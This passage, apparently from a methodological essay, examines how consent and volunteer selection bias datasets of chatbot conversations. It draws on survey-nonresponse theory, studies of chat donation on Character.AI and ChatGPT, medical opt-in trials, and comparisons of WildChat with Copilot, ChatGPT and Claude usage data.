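Reinhart and Tibshirani explain the rise with a model of two equal groups. People in the reluctant group are half as likely to have had the vaccine as people in the keen group, and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. These ratios never change. Suppose that early on, 20% of the keen group and 10% of the reluctant group have had a dose. The true rate is 15%, but the survey shows 18% because four out of five answers come from the keen group. Later, the rates are 80% and 40%, so the true rate is 60% and the survey shows 72%. The error has grown from 3 points to 12, and the data defect correlation has nearly tripled, even though people's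 willingness to answer hasn't changed.

This model only partly supports using the survey for trends. The survey would correctly show vaccination quadrupling, but it would put the rise at 54 points when the true rise was 45. Bradley and colleagues did find that the errors of the two big surveys had grown from a few points in January.

Yang and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey measured weekly changes in the US vaccination rate much more accurately than the rate itself. Its median effective sample size was 15 for the rate in a given week and 10,113 for the change from one week to the next. The survey also worked fairly well for comparing groups. It put the gap between women's and men's vaccination rates at about 5 points, against 7 in the official data, with an effective sample size of around 2,000.

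These gains are large, but small errors can add up if they are in the same direction. The median error in the weekly change was 0.7 points. Repeated every week for the 14 weeks of the study, that error would add up to about 10 points, which is roughly how much the error in the level grew.

The direction of a bias can also change. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared 34 German surveys of adults under 60 with official vaccination figures. The median error was 9.8 points, and 29 of the surveys differed from the official rate by more than sampling error could explain. Seven of the eight surveys from early in the campaign underestimated vaccination, while 23 of the 26 later ones overestimated it. Comparing an early survey with a late one would therefore have exaggerated the rise in vaccination.

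The share of chatbot conversations that concern emotional problems and the overall rate of sycophancy are both single averages, like the national vaccination rate. These are the figures most vulnerable to the error Meng's arithmetic describes, and the ones newspapers are most likely to repeat.

Measuring whether emotional conversations are becoming more common is more like measuring the weekly changes. Suppose their true share in the example doubles from 5% to 10%, and users remain half as likely to volunteer them as other conversations. The measured share rises from 2.56% to 5.26%. A researcher would correctly report that the share had about doubled, but would measure a rise of 2.7 percentage points instead of 5.

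But if the true share stays at 5% while users become as willing to share emotional conversations as any others, the measured share rises from 2.56% to 5%, which looks almost the same as a real doubling. A volunteer dataset is therefore safest for measuring trends over periods when the consent screen, the default setting and the mix of users stay the same. A comparison of Claude conversations from before and after Anthropic's new pop-up in 2025 would not meet these conditions.

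Topics, like states, are harder to rank when their shares are close. In Anthropic's guidance study, health and wellness led careers by 27% to 26%. If a volunteer sample came from the same population and people shared health conversations 5% less readily than career ones, careers would rank above health. Relationships, at 12%, would stay behind careers unless people shared those conversations more than twice as readily as career ones.

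Comparisons between topics can also be accurate despite a good deal of selection. If people withhold half of their relationship conversations, regardless of how the chatbot behaved in them, the measured rate of sycophancy within that topic will still be about right. It will be wrong if they prefer to share the conversations in which the chatbot took their side.

### When the recorded values are wrong

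Meng points out that his identity describes selection only if the recorded values are correct. Reinhart and Tibshirani think incorrect values are a serious problem for surveys, because people misunderstand questions, forget things or give the answer they think is expected. In one of their two deliberately silly examples, half of the population has had a vaccine, and an interviewer visits a perfect random sample but is so intimidating that everyone claims to have had it. The estimate is wrong by 50 percentage points with no selection bias, but a statistician who put that error into the identity would calculate a large data defect correlation.

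In the other example, only vaccinated people answer, and half of them misread the question and say they are unvaccinated. The survey shows 50% vaccinated, which is the true rate. The calculated data defect correlation is close to zero, even though the selection is about as biased as it could be.

The wording of the real surveys may also have mattered. Axios–Ipsos asked whether people knew anyone who had received the vaccine. Respondents could answer that they had received it themselves, that a family member or someone else had, or that they knew nobody who had. The two larger surveys asked directly whether the respondent had been vaccinated. Reinhart and Tibshirani suggest that some unvaccinated people may have found it easier to answer honestly when they could say that someone they knew had been vaccinated.

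Bradley and colleagues' comparison still holds as a measure of total error despite this objection. The Delphi–Facebook figure was 17 points too high, whatever the reason, and a very small random sample with correct answers would have been as accurate. But who answered may not account for all 17 points.

Chatbot studies seldom ask people anything, but they have a similar weakness because they usually rely on software to label conversations as emotional. Suppose the software in the example correctly labels every emotional conversation but also labels 2.5% of the others as emotional. The volunteer sample would then show 5.0%, the true figure, because the labeling errors happen to cancel the effect of consent. If the company ran the same software on all million conversations, it would get 7.4%, a less accurate estimate despite the complete data.

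Comparing the two results would still reveal the selection, since the software makes the same kinds of mistakes in both. Anyone measuring selection should therefore label the volunteer sample and the comparison data the same way. Finding out whether either figure is correct requires checking the labels separately.

### Why a higher consent rate may not help

Getting more people to agree seems likely to reduce selection bias, and survey researchers long treated a high response rate as a sign of quality for much the same reason. *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) tested this idea by combining 59 studies designed to estimate nonresponse bias. These studies needed information about the people who didn't respond. Some used details already on the original list, some matched the people sampled to administrative records, and others went back to people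 who hadn't responded at first.

In a report on survey nonresponse, the US National Academies describe the correlation between nonresponse rates and bias across the 59 studies as very small. They point out that if the two had risen and fallen together, researchers could have reduced bias just by putting more effort and money into raising response rates.

The covariance formula explains why this doesn't reliably work. The average chance of inclusion is the denominator, so a higher consent rate would reduce the bias if the covariance stayed the same. But whatever persuades more people to share can also change the covariance. These are some possible results for the example, where the true share of emotional conversations is always 5%:

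| Other conversations shared | Emotional conversations shared | Overall consent rate | Measured emotional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9.75% | 2.56% |
| 80% | 40% | 78% | 2.56% |
| 20% | 6% | 19.3% | 1.55% |
| 20% | 15% | 19.75% | 3.80% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5.00% |

When the sharing rate rises from 5% to 40% for emotional conversations and from 10% to 80% for others, the consent rate and the covariance both become eight times as large, so the bias stays the same. For a yes-or-no quantity, only the ratio between the two sharing rates matters, and people are still half as willing to share emotional conversations as other ones. The researcher now has 780,000 conversations but gets the same wrong estimate, with a margin of error of less than 0.04 points. The data defect correlation has gone from −0.037 to −0.21 although the bias hasn't changed, which is another reason not to treat the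 correlation by itself as a measure of bias.

At a consent rate of about 20%, the error can be larger or smaller than before. If a company offers free credits for sharing, people might share many more requests for code but hardly any more conversations about their marriages, which would be close to the third row. If the company instead removes names and lets people check what will be shared, it might mostly persuade those who had something private to protect, as in the fourth row. The last row has no bias despite having the lowest consent rate, because people are equally willing to share both kinds of conversation.

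The average consent rate doesn't show these differences, and the covariance varies from question to question within the same dataset. A company could raise its consent rate and get a better estimate of how many people use its chatbot for translation but a worse estimate of how many use it for companionship.

Very high consent rates leave less room for error. Suppose 95% of the million conversations are in the data, and people refuse to share emotional ones about three times as often as others (14% against 4.5%). The measured share of emotional conversations would be 4.5%, half a point below the true share of 5%. In principle, however, the 50,000 missing conversations could include every emotional one, and the measured share would then be zero.

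## Who agrees to share and who declines

Comparing datasets such as WildChat and OpenAI's cannot show how consent affects the data, because the datasets differ in too many other ways. To isolate the effect of consent, a researcher has to ask a single group of people for their conversations and know something about those who refuse. The simplest way is to survey everyone before asking for their chats.

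### Companion chats

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors and other roles. They recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its chatbots. The survey asked about their well-being, their close friends and relatives, and how they used the chatbots. The 1,131 people who completed it received $4 each.

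Participants could then donate their chat logs for another $20. Donors had to install a Chrome extension, which saved the logs as a file on their computer. They chose which conversations to share and could remove sensitive passages before uploading the file. Only 237 people, or 21%, donated.

Because the other 894 had also answered the survey, Zhang and colleagues could estimate how each characteristic was related to donating among people who were alike on the others. These are their results converted into odds:

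| Characteristic | Change in the odds of donating |
|---|---|
| Being single | +49% |
| Longer use of Character.AI (per unit) | +28% |
| More self-disclosure to chatbots (per unit) | +46% |
| More intense use (per unit) | −43% |
| Higher well-being (per unit) | −17% |

The sizes of the last four can't be compared with each other because their units differ. The scale for "intense use" includes time spent, how many chatbots a person confides in, and whether they would be sorry to lose them, so the people who declined were often the most attached. Zhang and colleagues write that donors used the app more intensely, but this is probably a mistake, since the table of results and its caption both show the opposite.

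People who said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots were about as likely to donate their conversations as anyone else, but this estimate is imprecise. Their odds of donating could plausibly have been anywhere from 40% lower to 55% higher.

In this study, people who told chatbots more about themselves were more likely to donate their conversations, and so were people with lower well-being. This is surprising if one expects people to keep sensitive conversations private. One explanation is that some people are more open than others, so a person who readily tells a chatbot about a childhood trauma may also be more willing to let a researcher read about it.

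But the guess is about conversations, so a finding about people doesn't settle it. Suppose 100 open users and 100 guarded users have ten conversations each. Half of the open users' conversations and a tenth of the guarded users' are sensitive, so the true share is 30%. If 30% of the open users and 15% of the guarded users donate all their conversations, the measured share is 37%. If the same donors first remove half of their sensitive conversations, the measured share drops to 22%. If they remove about a quarter, it is roughly 30%, close to the true share.

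Donors in Zhang and colleagues' study left some sensitive material in. Emotional and social support came up in 80.3% of the donated sessions, and romantic role play in 68.0%. Some of the most revealing conversations were about suicidal thoughts. What they took out is unknown, and Zhang and colleagues warn that people may have reported selectively.

*Disclose with Care* (2026) provides some evidence about what people remove when given the chance. The experiment, with 188 people, tested chatbot interviews on a sensitive topic and let some participants revise the transcript at the end. Those who edited with the help of AI disclosed less identifying information, and the quality of the data did not decline. If chat donors behave the same way, they may delete a husband's name but leave in the quarrel with him. They may behave differently, though, because they are reviewing months of conversations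 they had thought were private, rather than an interview they had just given to researchers.

The table also doesn't show the bias in an average. In the covariance formula, that bias depends on the overall relationship between donating and the quantity measured, whereas the table compares people who are alike on everything else in it. If heavy users also disclose more, which seems likely, the effects of intensity and disclosure on donation partly cancel. A dataset could then contain about the right proportion of people who confide in chatbots, even though both factors strongly affect who donates.

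Selection might also affect relationships between variables. More intense use was associated with higher well-being in the full survey, but not in the analysis based on donated chats. Who donated could explain the difference, but the donated sample was also much smaller, and the analysis measured companionship differently. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for selection with a Heckman model, which estimates who donates alongside the result of interest. Their equation for donating included length of use, gender, age and relationship status. It left out self-disclosure, intensity of use and well-being, although all three predicted donating in their other analysis.

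It is unclear how far these results apply outside Character.AI. Much of what people write there is role play, and people may share an invented romance more readily than an account of a real divorce. Everyone in the study already answered personal questions for money. Some people who didn't donate may have been willing to, but used Character.AI only on their phones or couldn't get the extension to work. Zhang and colleagues think the procedure favored people who were comfortable with technology.

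*Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes a study in which Wedel and colleagues asked people to donate data from YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Both the donation rates and the characteristics that predicted donating differed by platform. They could easily differ between chatbots too, such as Character.AI and ChatGPT.

### Requests with less at stake

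In one study, heavy ChatGPT users were no more likely than others to decline to share records of their past survey work. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examined how often people on Prolific use ChatGPT to answer surveys. The researchers asked 767 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories in an earlier study for their past Prolific records, and 425 agreed while 342 did not. The earlier donations gave the researchers unusually good information about the people who declined.

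The researchers already had everyone's chats, so they could compare how much people who agreed to share and people who didn't used ChatGPT. The median was 0.252 conversations a day for those who agreed and 0.259 for those who didn't. Both groups sent a median of 1.18 messages a day. Differences in age, gender, ethnicity and country were also small.

This is only partly reassuring, because everyone in the comparison had already agreed to share their chats, and the second request was for work records, which most people would probably find less revealing. Of the 2,884 people eligible for the earlier study, just over a quarter completed it and donated their chat histories. If consent to share chats depends on what is in them, most of the selection had happened before the second request.

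Nearly everyone agreed to share in a Swiss study, *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (Wildemann and Ambach, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot that answered questions about upcoming referendums. After participants had asked it at least two questions, the researchers asked them to donate the anonymized conversation to help train an open-source Swiss language model. They varied the request by showing some people a label, modeled on food nutrition labels, that summarized how the model handled data, and by giving some a dashboard where they could limit the use of their conversation.

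| What people saw | Participants | Agreed to donate |
|---|---|---|
| Short text only | 50 | 90.0% |
| Label | 53 | 90.6% |
| Dashboard | 45 | 93.3% |
| Label and dashboard | 57 | 93.0% |

Overall, 188 of 205 people agreed, or 91.7%. Wildemann and Ambach conclude that neither the label nor the dashboard had any real effect. This conclusion is too strong, because only 17 people declined. The plausible effects of the dashboard range from roughly halving the odds of donating to quadrupling them.

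The true rate of agreement may also have been lower, because the researchers excluded 79 people who didn't finish the survey. Some may have left because they didn't want to donate. If all 79 left for that reason, the rate would have been about 66%. Participants believed the donation was real when they decided, but it was simulated, and the researchers never stored their conversations.

More important for chatbot research, participants had little to hide, because they were sharing a couple of questions about referendums that they had written for the study a few minutes earlier. When Wildemann and Ambach asked what had mattered most in their decision, one in six of those who answered said that the data wasn't personal. A 92% consent rate for such questions doesn't suggest that 92% of people would share a year of conversations with ChatGPT.

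The dashboard did change what people agreed to. Of the 102 people who used it, 73.5% allowed the use of full conversations, and the rest shared only their own questions or general topics. About two-thirds allowed academic research only, so although nearly everyone agreed to donate, a company could have used at most a third of the conversations for a commercial product. Detailed controls can therefore add a second round of selection after people agree, which a single consent rate would not show.

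### What people weigh when they decide

Who asks for data can matter more than what they promise about privacy. Wang, De Viti and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data*, asked 494 Americans to imagine that an organization wanted their medical record to help develop a treatment. Some read that the organization would make the data anonymous, restrict access to it, delete it later or use it only for that purpose. Others read no such promise.

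None of the promises had a detectable direct effect on willingness to donate. But the odds that people were willing to give their record were 62% lower for a for-profit organization than for a non-profit. People already expected non-profits to protect their data. When a non-profit made no promise, 89% said they would donate, though that group had only 21 people. The request was hypothetical, so people could say yes without having to share anything.

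People's willingness to share chats may not depend on who asks. If it does, a university and a chatbot company that asked the same users would get different samples. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that 82% of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive, rating it above the contents of emails and below phone conversations. They were no more accepting of sharing when the recipient was a university researcher or a charity. Perhaps a good cause persuades people to donate a medical record because they can easily see the benefit, which is harder to see when a stranger reads their chats.

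The evidence on education is inconsistent too. More educated people were more likely to donate in the Swiss experiment, but in the study by Wang and colleagues, people with a university degree were less willing to donate to a non-profit.

A theory from survey research makes such contradictions less surprising. Groves, Singer and Corning (2000) proposed in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* that people differ in how they weigh the features of a request. A feature's *leverage* is how much it matters to a particular person, and whether it counts for or against taking part. Its *salience* is how prominent the request makes it. A payment has a lot of leverage for someone short of money, but it can't influence their decision if the invitation doesn't mention it.

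Their test used a mail survey. People who were active in their community were more likely to answer, but a small cash payment had less effect on whether they did. Paying people therefore changed the mix of respondents as well as the number.

The opening of an invitation can affect who agrees to share their chats, and therefore how common a topic such as loneliness is in the collected conversations. Suppose a researcher asks two ChatGPT users, a lonely man and a programmer, for their chat logs. If the invitation begins "Help us understand loneliness", the man may agree because the subject matters to him, and the programmer may ignore it. If it begins "Earn $20 in ten minutes", the programmer may agree as well. If it begins by explaining that strangers will read the chats, the man may be the one who declines.

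On this view, there is no fixed type of person who shares. The theory could also explain why people with lower well-being were more willing to donate their chats in the Character.AI study, where Zhang and colleagues had just asked them about their well-being and then offered $20. They may have cared more about the subject or needed the money more, and the results don't show which.

A few small studies fit the theory. Chen and Pino (2026), in *Me Among Us*, asked 24 graduate students to donate their university calendars after exploring charts of the data. Seven of eight students agreed when the charts compared them with other students, five of eight when the charts showed only their own habits, and three of eight when the charts presented their data as part of the institution's. The donations were real, but the groups were so small that the differences could be due to chance. Bagdon, Combs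 and colleagues (2025), in *Donate or Create*, collected emotional social media posts by asking some people to donate real posts and others to write new ones. The people who responded to the two requests differed demographically.

### Consent in medical research

Medical researchers have studied consent for longer, because hospitals often know a good deal about patients who refuse to take part. Kho, Duffett and colleagues (2009), in *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records*, reviewed 17 studies that compared patients who let researchers use their records with patients who didn't. Of 161,604 eligible patients, 66.9% consented. The two groups differed in characteristics such as age, sex, income and health, but the direction and size of the differences varied between studies. Patients who consented were older in some studies and younger in others.

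A later review by De Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), *Opt-in and opt-out consent procedures for the reuse of routinely recorded health data in scientific research*, found a clearer pattern across 15 studies, nearly all of which used opt-in. On average, 84% of people consented under opt-in, and those who did were more likely than those who refused to be male, well educated and well off. In the only study that compared the two procedures, the consent rate was 21% under opt-in and 96% under opt-out. De Man and colleagues conclude that opt-in produces more bias than opt-out, but they had very little opt-out data.

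The best evidence on this comes from a randomized trial, in which the groups start out alike. Junghans, Feder and colleagues (2005), in *Recruiting patients to medical research*, invited 510 English patients with angina, a heart condition that causes chest pain, to a research clinic. The researchers contacted half of them only if they replied that they were willing, and the other half unless they said no.

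| | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Attended the clinic | 38% | 50% |
| Of those attending: had risk factors | 44% | 60% |
| Of those attending: took treatment for angina | 69% | 82% |
| Of those attending: had impaired everyday functioning | 9% | 20% |

A researcher using opt-in would have estimated a rate of serious impairment less than half the rate estimated by a researcher using opt-out. Neither estimate is necessarily right, because half of the patients in the opt-out group didn't come either. But a chatbot company that switched from opt-in to opt-out could see a similar jump in measured distress even if its users hadn't changed.

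Sicker patients were missing under opt-in, whereas on Character.AI people with higher well-being were less likely to donate. The effort of taking part may explain the difference. A patient with chest pain had to answer a letter and then travel to a clinic, which is harder for someone who is sicker. A Character.AI user could donate from home. A long or complicated donation procedure might therefore exclude chatbot users in distress, even if they don't mind anyone reading their conversations.

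### The likely direction of the bias

Reasonable evidence suggests that donated companion chatbot data overrepresents people who confide in chatbots, compared with otherwise similar users, and underrepresents the most attached users. Studies of donated chats may therefore understate emotional dependence, even if they overstate how readily people disclose things. This evidence comes from one study, though, and donors may have removed enough conversations to reverse the effect on disclosure.

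For general-purpose chatbots, donors' mood probably matters less than which conversations they hold back. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, analyzed the donated histories of 766 people who had also answered a questionnaire about depression. Mental health was the subject of 5.7% of the average person's conversations among those with at least moderate symptoms, and 3.1% among the rest. About a quarter of the donors were in the first group, so the overall average was 3.8%.

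Suppose these 766 people were the whole population, and a new study asked them for their chats. If the people with more symptoms were twice as likely to donate as the others, the measured average would rise to 4.2%. If they were half as likely, it would fall to 3.5%. Even strong selection by mood has a fairly small effect here, because most of what depressed people ask ChatGPT is not about mental health. But if everyone donated and held back half of their mental-health conversations, the average would fall to about 1.9%.

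The direction of the bias is unknown for conversations with general-purpose chatbots about relationships, health and other personal troubles. Open people may be more likely to donate, which would raise the share of such conversations, but donors deleting individual conversations would lower it. The direction is also unknown for coding and office work. A programmer may see nothing private in a question about a sorting algorithm but refuse to share anything that contains an employer's code. For short questions on public matters, like those in the Swiss experiment, consent itself probably causes little bias, as long as the people who left the survey early weren't very different from those who stayed.

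Researchers could easily measure some of this selection. A donation tool like the one for Character.AI could sort conversations into broad topics on the donor's own computer, count how many of each the donor removed, and send the researchers only those counts. Researchers could then tell whether donors removed conversations about their marriages more often than conversations about homework, though they would still know nothing about the conversations of people who refused to donate at all.

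## What volunteered conversations suggest about user needs

Records from Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot make a useful comparison for WildChat because Microsoft did not ask Copilot's users to donate their conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson compared random samples of Copilot records from April to September 2024 with WildChat-4.8M. One sample had 175,061 conversations, and the other had every conversation from 11,905 users. The language model GPT-4o-mini sorted the conversations from both chatbots into 30 subjects.

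Low-activity users were active on 1 to 10 days, and high-activity users on 26 or more. The figures are averages across users, so one talkative person can't dominate a group.

| Subject | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
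| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Small talk | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.4% |

WildChat's occasional users wanted creative writing about six times as often as Copilot's, and programming help almost three times as often. They asked about travel a fifth as often. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat has too many "power users", because Copilot's frequent users differ from its occasional ones in similar ways. Health doesn't fit this explanation, because Copilot's frequent users asked about it more than its occasional users did, while WildChat's users asked about it less.

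To compare all 30 subjects at once, Hicke and Tomlinson used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two groups have identical shares and grows as the shares move apart. If *p* and *q* are a subject's shares in the two groups and *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, then:

divergence = ½ × sum of *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ × sum of *q* log(*q*/*m*)

Each sum runs over all 30 subjects. For creative writing, the shares of 3.5% and 21.6% average 12.55%, and the subject contributes 0.036 using natural logarithms. The total for all subjects is about 0.085, so creative writing accounts for over 40% of the divergence between the two chatbots' occasional users.

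The published value for subjects is 0.28 between WildChat and Copilot's low-activity users, and 0.19 for its high-activity users. For users' aims, such as looking up a fact or generating text, the values are 0.34 and 0.26. (These seem to be square roots of the divergence, which some software reports instead. A divergence of 0.085 has a square root of 0.29, and the largest possible value is about 0.83.) WildChat is therefore closer to Copilot's most active users than to its occasional ones, but it doesn't match either group well.

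Effective sample size is one way to express how large these gaps are. If the true share of programming were 5.1%, WildChat's figure would be wrong by 9.4 percentage points. The standard deviation for a true share of 5.1% is 0.22, so WildChat would estimate the share about as accurately as (0.22 ÷ 0.094)², or about five, randomly chosen conversations. The equivalent number would be about one for creative writing and about 46 for travel. This is only an illustration, because WildChat was not collected to describe Copilot users, and the gaps reflect every difference between the two services.

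The Copilot and WildChat samples differ in many ways. Copilot was part of a search engine, and at the start of the study 62.4% of its conversations were simple factual lookups, compared with 32.2% in WildChat. The Copilot sample covers only people who used the English interface, while WildChat has many languages. Hicke and Tomlinson also excluded IP addresses with more than 161 WildChat conversations and those that several people seemed to share. This removed 677,000 conversations, probably including many from the heaviest users, so the true contrast with Copilot may be even larger.

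### Conversations sent by programs

Some of WildChat's users were evidently computer programs. Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation as "templated" if at least 100 conversations in the dataset shared its first 500 characters. They found 774 templates, and the templated conversations make up 39% of the public version of WildChat-4.8M. The most common template, which appears 200,698 times, is a prompt for a conversational, emoji-using AI named Zexy in a group chat for the online game Blockman Go. Another is a request for recipe ingredients in French, and another is for checking whether a text is a job advertisement.

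Most of this traffic came after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson used only earlier conversations. Even without the templates, the later data has an implausible number of users and conversations, so deleting them would not have been enough. Someone who measures user needs in the full release may count one developer's project 200,000 times.

This traffic might help explain why Ma and colleagues, in their Australian study of conversations up to July 2025, found that self-expression became more common over time. They identified Australians by the country recorded for the internet address, so they would count a program running on a server in Sydney as an Australian user. A chatbot's small talk with gamers would probably be classified as self-expression. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by searching the Australian conversations for the Zexy template.

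### ChatGPT, Claude and posts about AI

Company records avoid some of these problems, but they don't provide a single answer about what people need either. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) classified 4.2% of ChatGPT messages as programming, 1.9% as relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role play. The largest categories in mid-2025 were practical guidance (about 29%), writing (24%) and seeking information (24%).

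Programming is much more common on Claude than on ChatGPT. The earlier Anthropic study put it at 33%, and a newer one, using data from February 2026, put it at 35%, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Part of the gap between 4.2% and 33% exists because the studies counted different things. The ChatGPT figure is a share of all messages, whereas the Claude figure is a share of only those conversations that might involve a task from someone's job. Among ChatGPT's work messages, technical help fell from 18% in July 2024 to just over 10% a year later. That category also includes mathematics and data analysis, so programming's share must have been lower. Comparing only work-related use would therefore narrow the gap, but programming's share on ChatGPT would still be roughly half of Claude's or less.

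Another part comes from which tools programmers use. Technical help fell from 12% to about 5% of all ChatGPT messages in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers were moving to dedicated coding tools and to using the models directly through the API. These figures no longer count a programmer who switches from ChatGPT to Codex, even though that person still needs help with code.

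The mix of users also changes. In ChatGPT's first few months, about 80% of active users whose names suggested a gender had typically masculine names. By June 2025, slightly more than half had typically feminine names, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that women's share of use, as inferred from names, kept growing. Chatterji and colleagues found that users with masculine names were more likely to ask for technical help, while users with feminine names were more likely to ask for writing help and practical guidance. Even a representative dataset from 2023 would therefore probably overstate programming's share of use today.

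Claude usage seems to be shifting in a similar way. Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report describes a rise in personal questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance. It suggests that early adopters favor uses like coding, while later adopters bring a wider range of tasks. The June 2026 report introduced a new classifier, a higher sampling rate and a different grouping of products, so readers who compare the two reports could mistake some effects of these changes in method for changes in what people want.

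The largest disagreement is about emotional support. Zao-Sanders's ranking, which put therapy and companionship first, was based on what people wrote about AI online. People have more reason to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that explained fractions. In a million ChatGPT messages, about 19,000 would concern relationships and personal reflection, and 102,000 would ask for tutoring or teaching. If people posted about one in 1,000 of the relationship messages and one in 10,000 of the learning messages, there would be 19 posts about relationships and 10 about learning. The ranking therefore can't show which uses are common, though it may be a good guide to which ones people find remarkable.

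Shared links have a milder form of the same problem. *ShareChat* sorted messages into the categories from OpenAI's study. Writing made up 10.6% of the messages in shared ChatGPT conversations, compared with 36% in OpenAI's data in July 2024 and 24% a year later. Seeking information was more common in the shared links, at 34.2%, than in OpenAI's data, where it rose from 14% to 24% over the same period. People may be more likely to share an interesting answer than a corrected cover letter, which would explain both differences.

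Labeling errors could also explain the gap of about 13 points in writing. *ShareChat* labeled messages with a small language model that agreed with human labels on 82% of 100 English messages. The remaining 18% is larger than the gap, so errors alone could in principle produce it, but only if most of them moved messages out of the writing category.

### Languages and countries

English dominates the public datasets, but its share varies widely. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) sampled 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that 76.3% were in English. They contrast this with an estimate that English speakers make up 25.9% of the world's internet users. The comparison exaggerates the bias if the target population is chatbot users, who weren't a cross-section of internet users in 2023. But English is also far more common in LMSYS-Chat-1M than in WildChat's first release,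 where it accounts for about half of the conversations.

In *ShareChat*, 61.8% of conversations are in English and 18.0% in Japanese, and no other language reaches 3%. Japanese probably doesn't account for nearly a fifth of the world's chatbot use. Japanese users may be more willing to post their conversations, or the Internet Archive may have saved more of the pages where they post them.

A dataset's mix of countries affects its mix of topics. *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) compared ChatGPT use in the four countries. India had the highest share of programming, at 7.6%. Brazil had the lowest share of programming but the highest share of health and self-care, and Pakistan had the highest share of translation. If a dataset gained Indian users and lost Brazilian ones, interest in programming would appear to grow even if nobody's habits changed.

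The study also gives some reason to trust comparisons between groups more than the shares themselves. Its high figure for programming in India agrees with OpenAI's data, in which Indian users ask about coding roughly three times as much as the global median. Both the study and OpenAI found that men ask for more technical help and women for more practical guidance.

### How much is due to consent

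None of these comparisons isolates the effect of consent. Even the two closest ones mix it with other differences:

| | WildChat and Copilot | Shared ChatGPT links and OpenAI's study |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Users volunteered; users weren't asked to | Users posted a link; users didn't opt out of training |
| Product | Different | Same |
| Period | Partly the same | Partly the same |
| Language | Any; English interface only | Any |
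| What counts | Average across users in both | Every user message; one message per conversation |
| Labeling | Same model | Same categories, different models |

Researchers can remove some differences between conversation datasets, but usually not all. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question chatbots' answers, used only English exchanges and limited its WildChat data to the United States. It could not limit the *ShareChat* data to one country, and it warns that comparisons between the two datasets still mix the effects of collection method, geography and model version.

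Suppose WildChat's potential users had the same needs as Copilot's occasional users, and consent alone caused the difference in the figures. WildChat's potential users would then have to share programming conversations 3.2 times as readily as their other conversations, creative writing 7.6 times as readily, and travel conversations less than a fifth as readily.

These numbers make consent an unlikely main cause, since few people would mind sharing a conversation about hotels in Lisbon. More likely, people who wanted a hotel used a search engine, while people who wanted a long story went where GPT-4 was free. For comparison, in the randomized trial of English angina patients, opt-out recruitment raised the share with impaired functioning from 9% to 20%, a factor of 2.5 in the odds. So a consent procedure can have a large effect, but a factor of 7.6 would be extraordinary.

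Selection bias is a more plausible explanation for the gap in health conversations. It would account for WildChat's lower figure if people were about 30% less likely to share health conversations than other conversations, and many people do consider their health private. But the whole gap could also come from the difference between the products, since a search engine attracts people with symptoms to look up.

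The effect of consent on these topic shares is therefore unknown, and for some topics it may be zero or opposite to the total gap. Measuring it would require comparing conversations from a single chatbot over the same weeks, using the same topic labels. For example, Microsoft could show WildChat's consent screen to a random half of Copilot's new users, let everyone continue whether or not they agreed, and compare the topics of those who agreed with the topics of the whole group.

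### Which findings survive

Some conclusions about needs hold up even though the sample is skewed. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined 573,453 English conversations from WildChat's first release, including the toxic ones that the public version leaves out. They found that 34% involved fiction, which they defined broadly to include role play, erotica and "what if" questions about existing characters. On 300 conversations that they had labeled by hand, their classifier found 94% of the fiction, and 97% of the conversations it labeled as fiction were fiction.

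The 34% is still a poor measure of how many people want fiction, because a few users wrote most of the fiction conversations. According to Gupta and colleagues, 2% of the fiction users account for more than 80% of these conversations. They estimate 10,082 such users, so about 200 people produced over a quarter of all the English conversations in the release. One of them made thousands of requests for nearly the same scene, in which a character from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* goes into labor at school. When Gupta and colleagues kept only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%.

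Filtering out toxic conversations also changes which uses appear common. About 35% of the fiction conversations carry WildChat's toxic label, compared with 17% of all the English ones, so removing every toxic conversation would reduce fiction's share from 34% to about 27%. The effect on sexual material is greater. Gupta and colleagues classified 10% of the conversations as explicit, but in the filtered data Hicke and Tomlinson found only 0.4% adult content for low-activity users, less than the 0.6% on Copilot. Averaging across users explains some of the gap between 10% and 0.4%, but someone who saw only the filtered data might still conclude that WildChat's users had hardly any interest in erotica.

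OpenAI's study suggests that fiction is a small part of ordinary ChatGPT use. Fiction was the least common of the study's five kinds of writing. Fiction and personal messages together made up a third of all writing, so fiction alone was at most a sixth. Writing was 36% of messages in July 2024 and fell after that, so fiction was at most about 6% of messages. This is far below 34% but fairly close to the 7.1% that Gupta and colleagues found with one conversation per user.

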